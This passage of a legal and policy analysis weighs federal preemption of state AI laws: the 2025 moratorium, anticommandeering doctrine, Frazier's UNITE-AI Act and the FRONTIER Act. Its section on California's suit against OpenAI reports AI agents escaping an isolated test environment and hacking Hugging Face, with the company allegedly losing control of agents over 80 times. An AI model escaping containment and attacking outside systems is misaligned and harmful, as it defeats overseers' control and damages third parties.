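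| Federal law | State rules it displaced | What Congress put in their place |
|---|---|---|
| Airline Deregulation Act (1978) | Rules on airlines' rates, routes and services | Much lighter federal regulation |
| Nutrition labeling law (1990) | States' own labeling rules | Federal rules that states could enforce but not change |
| Telecommunications Act (1996) | Rules that kept companies from offering telephone service | Federal and state regulators remained, with instructions to hold back in some cases |
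| Internet Tax Freedom Act (1998) | Multiple and discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce | No federal tax |
| Law on genetically modified food (2016) | Vermont's labeling requirement and any others like it | A weaker federal labeling standard |

The airline and internet tax laws show that Congress sometimes preempts state rules without writing equivalent federal ones, but both laws were narrow. Bullock notes that the airline act left in place state laws on lost luggage, airport zoning and much else. O'Donoghue likewise rejects the comparison with internet taxes because an AI moratorium would have barred states from regulating an entire sector. She adds that even the tobacco industry, when it asked Congress to preempt state smoking rules in 1965, accepted that it would need a light federal law requiring warning labels.

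Congress had also decided in 1978 that competition should determine airline fares and routes. Frazier and Thierer proposed no comparable policy for AI safety and left the content of any federal rules for later. None of their precedents supports preempting state rules for a whole technology without first deciding what federal policy should be.

A moratorium might also face a legal obstacle. Under the anticommandeering rule, Congress may not order state legislatures to pass laws or refrain from passing them. Fu and Phillips-Robins read the Supreme Court's decisions to mean that Congress can bar state laws in a field only if it also regulates private companies or people in that field. Farlow thinks the commerce clause clearly permits a moratorium.

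Bullock takes a position between Frazier and the defenders of the states. He agrees that the federal government should ideally do most of the regulating of frontier development, and he accepts that premature state rules can become entrenched. But he thinks Congress should divide authority over AI one issue at a time, over many years, because nobody can predict which problems will be local.

Electricity is one of Frazier's examples. In the 1880s, power could travel only a few miles, and cities mostly regulated it. States began to take over in 1907. Once power could cross state lines, courts struck down state rules on interstate sales. In 1935, Congress gave a federal agency authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales but left retail sales to the states. In the 1880s, Congress would have had little evidence for where to draw that line.

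Bullock would therefore preempt only what a federal policy covers. If Congress required frontier developers to be transparent and protected their whistleblowers, it could displace the parts of SB 53 on those two subjects, but it should not use the same bill to override state laws on self-driving cars. He also suggests that preemption might expire after two years, because AI changes quickly.

Bullock objects to preempting first partly because Congress would give up leverage. Companies that want relief from state laws have a reason to accept federal rules in exchange, and they would lose that reason if Congress granted the relief at once. Congress would also lose the chance to see which state rules work. Bullock admits that his approach may let some bad state laws take effect, but he expects such laws to strengthen the case for preemption. Vermont's requirement to label genetically modified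 food fits this pattern. President Obama signed the federal law overriding it less than a month after the requirement took effect.

Congress may not always move that fast, and Bullock says that polarization has made legislation harder to pass than ever. But on frontier models, he and Frazier differ mainly over what should happen first. Fu and Phillips-Robins also think the case for federal regulation is strongest for model development, and they suggest starting with transparency. Because the state frontier laws are few and similar, Congress could replace them with one national version with little loss of safety. Their similarity also makes it less urgent to remove them before that version exists.

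### California's suit against OpenAI

An incident in July 2026 seriously tested Frazier and Thierer's claim that general law can cover AI's harms. AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) got out of an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing them and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California had a frontier law in force, but the incident fell outside its disclosure and enforcement rules, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

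California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and its public nuisance statute, neither of which is specific to AI. But the unfair competition law lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other statutes, so the caption alone does not rule out a claim based on SB 53.

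Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed protections from its models during testing, missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. He says the company admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times in testing. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major lab has identified.

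The suit gives Frazier and Thierer some support, because a general law allowed California to act where its frontier law did not. Others have also sued AI companies under general law. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harms it attributes to ChatGPT, with claims including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance (National Law Review, 2026). Four days before Bonta sued, advocacy groups sued five AI companies under the same California unfair competition law (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

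Bonta has not yet won his suit, however, and he filed it four months after the attack. He also had trouble finding out what had happened. He says OpenAI answered his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A duty to report such incidents would give the state information without a fight over subpoenas. Even though general law was available, OpenAI itself asked California in August to strengthen its frontier law, SB 53, by extending it to models still in training or evaluation and requiring developers to monitor them for serious incidents.

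The suit creates another difficulty for Frazier because the general law it relies on is also state law. Boone notes that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over its chatbot when Bonta filed. If Bonta wins, a California judge could decide how OpenAI must contain and monitor its models during development, which would affect users everywhere. Frazier and Thierer objected to trial courts deciding what "reasonable care" means in building a model. Public nuisance is even less specific, and the companies would have no published list of duties to follow.

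Congress could block such suits, but then general law would no longer fill the gap. Hank Johnson, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, warned about this at the House Judiciary Committee hearing. He cited *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a 2008 medical device case. The Supreme Court held in that case that a federal ban on differing state "requirements" also covered duties under the common law, the rules judges develop case by case. Johnson argued that a broadly worded AI preemption law could therefore end negligence and product liability claims as well, including those of families whose children had died after using chatbots.

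Johnson acknowledged that Congress could avoid this by saying so in the statute. Frazier and Thierer said their moratorium would leave existing laws in force. An exception for generally applicable law would protect the families' claims. It would probably also protect Bonta's suit, and therefore a state's power to change how a frontier lab develops its models.

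## The moratorium fight and Frazier's draft bill

The moratorium that Frazier and Thierer supported would have barred states and localities from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years, with an exception for generally applicable law. The moratorium was a provision of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large budget bill that the House of Representatives passed on May 22, 2025.

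Frazier and Thierer (2025) explained in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* that the definitions were broad. An automated decision system could be any process based on statistics or data analysis that produced a score or recommendation and materially influenced a human decision. States could still enforce laws that made AI easier to deploy, and they could charge reasonable fees. The most important exception covered laws that treated AI the same as other systems doing a comparable job.

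Frazier and Thierer advised states to write laws that did not single out AI. For example, a state could strengthen its discrimination law for all automated decision systems that lenders use, instead of banning only discrimination by AI. But the moratorium also covered automated decision systems, so it might still have blocked such a law. A law that also covered human loan officers would have had a better chance of surviving. Frazier and Thierer acknowledged that the moratorium's text did not define "regulating" and that the phrase "comparable functions" could lead to litigation.

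The moratorium was in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with 51 votes instead of the 60 it often needs. The Senate's Byrd rule, however, excludes provisions from these bills if they have no effect on the budget or only an incidental one. Opponents said the moratorium concerned state authority, not the budget. Supporters pointed to the $500 million in AI spending that accompanied it and to the tax revenue that a national market might bring in.

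Under the Senate version, a state that accepted certain funds from a $42 billion federal broadband program could not have enforced its AI laws for ten years, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Eliminating State Law “Obstruction” of National Artificial Intelligence Policy*. This condition made the provision look more like a budget measure. The Senate text also expressly protected generally applicable law, "such as a body of common law", which would have protected negligence suits more clearly than the House's comparison with non-AI systems.

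State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed the moratorium, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. At the end of June, Senators Ted Cruz of Texas and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed on a five-year version that allowed state laws on child safety and on copying artists' voices and likenesses. Blackburn withdrew about a day later, saying the language could still let large technology companies exploit children, creators and conservatives.

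On July 1, the day after Frazier defended the moratorium in the National Law Review, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, said Congress should not run over good state consumer protection laws. Cruz also voted for removal, so the count overstates the opposition.

### The anticommandeering objection

Some critics also thought the moratorium violated the anticommandeering rule, which bars Congress from giving orders to state legislatures. They relied on *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports gambling but did not itself ban the gambling. The House text, which began "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce", looked like a similar order.

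In *Moratoria After Murphy*, Yale law student Jared Riggs replies that the wording doesn't matter. He notes that the Airline Deregulation Act is also worded as a limit on what states may enact or enforce, but the Court in *Murphy* read it as giving airlines a right to operate without state interference. Riggs thinks courts could read an AI moratorium the same way.

A harder question is whether Congress must also regulate the companies itself, as Fu and Phillips-Robins believe. *Murphy* gives them some support, because it describes every form of preemption as based on a federal law that regulates private actors. Riggs answers that the Court has never struck down an express preemption clause for lacking a regulatory scheme. He also points out that judges strike down some state laws under the dormant commerce clause when Congress has enacted nothing, and argues that Congress can surely do the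 same by statute.

Riggs probably has the better argument. The gambling law required states to keep restricting people, while the moratorium would have freed companies from restrictions, and that freedom is much easier to describe as a right. His comparison with the dormant commerce clause is weaker, because judges use that doctrine only against laws that discriminate or burden commerce too heavily, and a moratorium would also suspend laws that do neither.

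Riggs also notes that if Congress blocked only new laws, Californians might remain bound by an old rule while Montanans were free of an identical new one, making it unclear what right Congress had given everyone. He says it would be a right not to be subject to AI laws passed after a certain date. The House text avoided this problem by suspending existing laws as well. Riggs still thinks broad preemption without a federal standard is a bad idea, but believes Congress has the power to enact it.

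### The UNITE-AI Act

Frazier published his own bill on September 23, 2025, five days after he testified. He named it the Uniform National Innovation & Technology Enablement for AI Act (UNITE-AI Act) in *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation* (Frazier, 2025) and invited comments. The bill was much narrower than the moratorium he had defended in June. It would last three years, not ten, and would preempt only state laws governing "AI innovation", which means designing, training and distributing models for general availability. This includes deciding whether to release a model or publish it for anyone to download.

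States could still regulate the use of AI in areas such as hiring, schools and policing, and could set rules for the AI systems they buy. But a law on use would lose its protection from preemption if it regulated conduct outside the state, effectively regulated development or conflicted with another state's lawful rules. The last condition is odd in a bill meant to let states experiment, since their experiments will sometimes differ.

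In a close case, courts would consider whether the law mainly addresses a local concern, whether it requires changes to models or only governs people who use them in the state, and how its interstate impact compares with its local benefits. This resembles the *Pike* balancing that some justices rejected in the pork case, except that Congress would instruct judges to do it.

A state could ask for a waiver from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Frazier compares the process to how the Food and Drug Administration oversees clinical trials. The state would have to describe the local problem, consider alternatives and commit to measuring the law's effects. The law would have to expire within 18 months unless the legislature renewed it with a new waiver, and all waivers would end with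 the three-year moratorium.

The bill would also let people and companies from other states sue to block a state law. They could sue in their home federal court and recover their legal fees if they won. This follows from Frazier's argument about consent. A lab in Texas can't vote against New York's legislators, so he would let it challenge their laws in court.

The bill creates no federal safety duties. NIST would run the waiver program, but the bill expressly gives it no independent power to regulate AI development. A lab would therefore have no federal or state frontier safety law to follow unless a state obtained a waiver. Some effects might also outlast the three years because, under one clause, preempted laws would not revive without new legislation.

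The scope of the exception for general law is also uncertain. The bill preserves state laws that "incidentally affect AI", such as product liability, but not requirements on how companies build models. If Bonta won his suit under general law, OpenAI could argue that a court order about how it tests models in effect regulates development.

### New York's law under Frazier's test

Suppose Congress had passed the UNITE-AI Act and New York wanted to enforce the RAISE Act as amended in 2026. The RAISE Act mainly requires developers to publish safety documents, file disclosures and report incidents.

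A court would probably call the act a regulation of development, because it applies to companies that train frontier models regardless of how anyone uses the models in New York, and because a catastrophe would not be a specifically local concern. But New York would have a good argument that the act does not require changes to models, since its duties concern disclosure. The act does not fit the description of a regulation of use either, because it does not govern users or deployers.

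It is also hard to predict how a judge would weigh interstate impact against local benefit. The paperwork costs little compared with training a frontier model, but people everywhere can read what a lab publishes, so the judge would have to decide how much of that benefit goes to New Yorkers.

If New York lost, it could apply for a waiver. NIST would have to find that the law met all five of these criteria:

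| Waiver criterion | In New York's favor | Against New York |
|---|---|---|
| Local benefits justify any cost to AI innovation elsewhere | Residents learn about serious risks at little cost to labs | The risks are not particular to New York |
| Minimal impact outside the state | Labs need not change their models | Most leading labs are in California |
| An innovative and necessary approach | No federal law imposes these duties | California has nearly the same law |
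| Expiry within 18 months and a plan to study the results | New York could add both | The legislature would have to renew the law by July 2028 |
| Consistency with national security and competitiveness | Disclosure does not stop a lab from building models | Federal officials would have wide discretion |

New York rewrote the act to reduce the burden of differing rules, but the resulting similarity to California's law could lead to the state being denied a waiver under Frazier's bill. A waiver is not supposed to duplicate efforts under way elsewhere. Yet the state must also explain how it will avoid conflicts with other states' laws, which is easiest if it copies them.

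The application also requires a state to certify that its law will not force people outside the state to comply. A literal reading would rule out almost any New York law on frontier developers. NIST could read the requirement more loosely, since the approval criteria allow minimal effects elsewhere.

### The president tries without Congress

By November 17, 2025, House Republican leaders were reportedly considering another attempt at preemption, this time in the annual defense bill, as the Center for American Progress noted in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. President Trump said that month that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). Congress left preemption out of the bill. The law firm Manatt counts this as the second time Congress rejected a moratorium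 (*Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws*, 2025).

Trump signed an executive order on December 11 that directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order also called for a legislative proposal to preempt state laws, though not those on child safety, data center infrastructure or state procurement, as Arroyo notes in a summary for Lawfare. The Justice Department announced the task force on January 9, 2026 (Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*).

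The Yale Journal on Regulation essay, which discussed a leaked draft of the order, objects that courts should not hear many such cases if the Justice Department brings them. Dormant commerce clause suits usually come from companies that stand to lose money, and the federal executive has rarely if ever brought one. The essay argues that allowing it to do so would give presidents more power over interstate commerce at the expense of Congress. The objection is stronger because the Senate had just rejected a moratorium. But the objection would not protect a state for long, since an AI company affected by the state's law could sue instead.

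Both kinds of plaintiff soon appeared in Colorado, where Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department each sued over the state's AI discrimination law. Before any court ruled, Governor Polis signed a milder replacement on May 14, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado had already delayed the law and was reconsidering it, though the suits may have added pressure.

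In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. As of November 29, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force or the commission would get a court ruling before Congress passed a statute.

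Meanwhile, Frazier and Thierer were appealing to Congress. In February 2026, they suggested that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation establish guidelines similar to the state laws. This went further than the UNITE-AI Act, which had given NIST little more than the waiver program. On March 20, the White House published its own recommendations to Congress, calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

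### The Obernolte-Trahan bills

In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Trahan joined him after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose ability to carry out cyberattacks alarmed many officials.

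Like Frazier, Obernolte and Trahan proposed to preempt state rules on AI development for three years and to leave rules on its use to the states. But their draft would have required large developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits, with state attorneys general helping to enforce the rules (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026)). It would also have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year, up from $15 million.

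Bullock thought this was the best federal plan for frontier AI so far, but that the preemption made the draft harmful on balance. The preemption covered state laws "specifically regulating" development, a phrase no earlier preemption statute had used. Bullock expected courts to look at what a law does, not just how it is worded. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court did not let California get around a federal law on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat instead.

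On that reading, the draft would have preempted far more than the three frontier laws. Bullock's list includes a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also include laws on children's chatbots, if companies could obey them only by changing how they train models. He worried more about the stronger laws that states might otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029. Trahan's office gave a much shorter list of the laws the draft would preempt. Bullock said he would accept preemption of state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting if Congress enacted strong federal laws on the same subjects.

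On July 23, the sponsors and four other members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, which comes close to that trade. The office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws the preemption section targets.

| | UNITE-AI Act | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws preempted | Rules on developing and releasing models | Laws "specifically regulating" development | Developer duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |
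| Length of preemption | Three years | Three years | No end date in the preemption section |
| Federal safety duties | None | Risk plans, incident reports and audits | The same kinds of duties, plus emergency orders |
| Role for states on frontier safety | Temporary laws with a waiver | Enforcing the federal rules | Enforcing the federal rules |

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days, then for renewable 90-day periods. It would also bar other federal officials, including the president, from restricting a model on those grounds in any other way. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it. Bullock cited that improvised decision as a reason for Congress to legislate.

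*The FRONTIER Act* (2026) more clearly preempts the RAISE Act than Frazier's bill does, because its listed subjects include publishing safety documents and reporting incidents. But it forbids states to adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, and New York might argue that its duties are not new if they took effect before the federal law, although the sponsors clearly meant to displace them.

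The bill is also clearer about generally applicable laws. It preserves those that "do not target artificial intelligence developers", without requiring, as Frazier does, that their effect on AI be incidental. Bonta's nuisance claim would therefore probably survive, but a claim that relied on a violation of SB 53 would be harder to sustain once Congress had preempted the relevant duties.

The House referred the bill to committee the day it was introduced. Five days later, Frazier published the obstruction doctrine, which does not depend on Congress.

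The November elections then changed the terms of the negotiation by giving Democrats control of the House from January 2027. On November 19, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let state laws stand if they are more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) identifies Matt Schruers, CCIA's head, as leading the industry side against the states.

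A federal floor would set the safety rules that Frazier's own bill lacked, but it would not create the uniformity he wants. California could still add duties for labs whose models the whole country uses, and someone would have to decide whether each addition was more protective than the federal rule.
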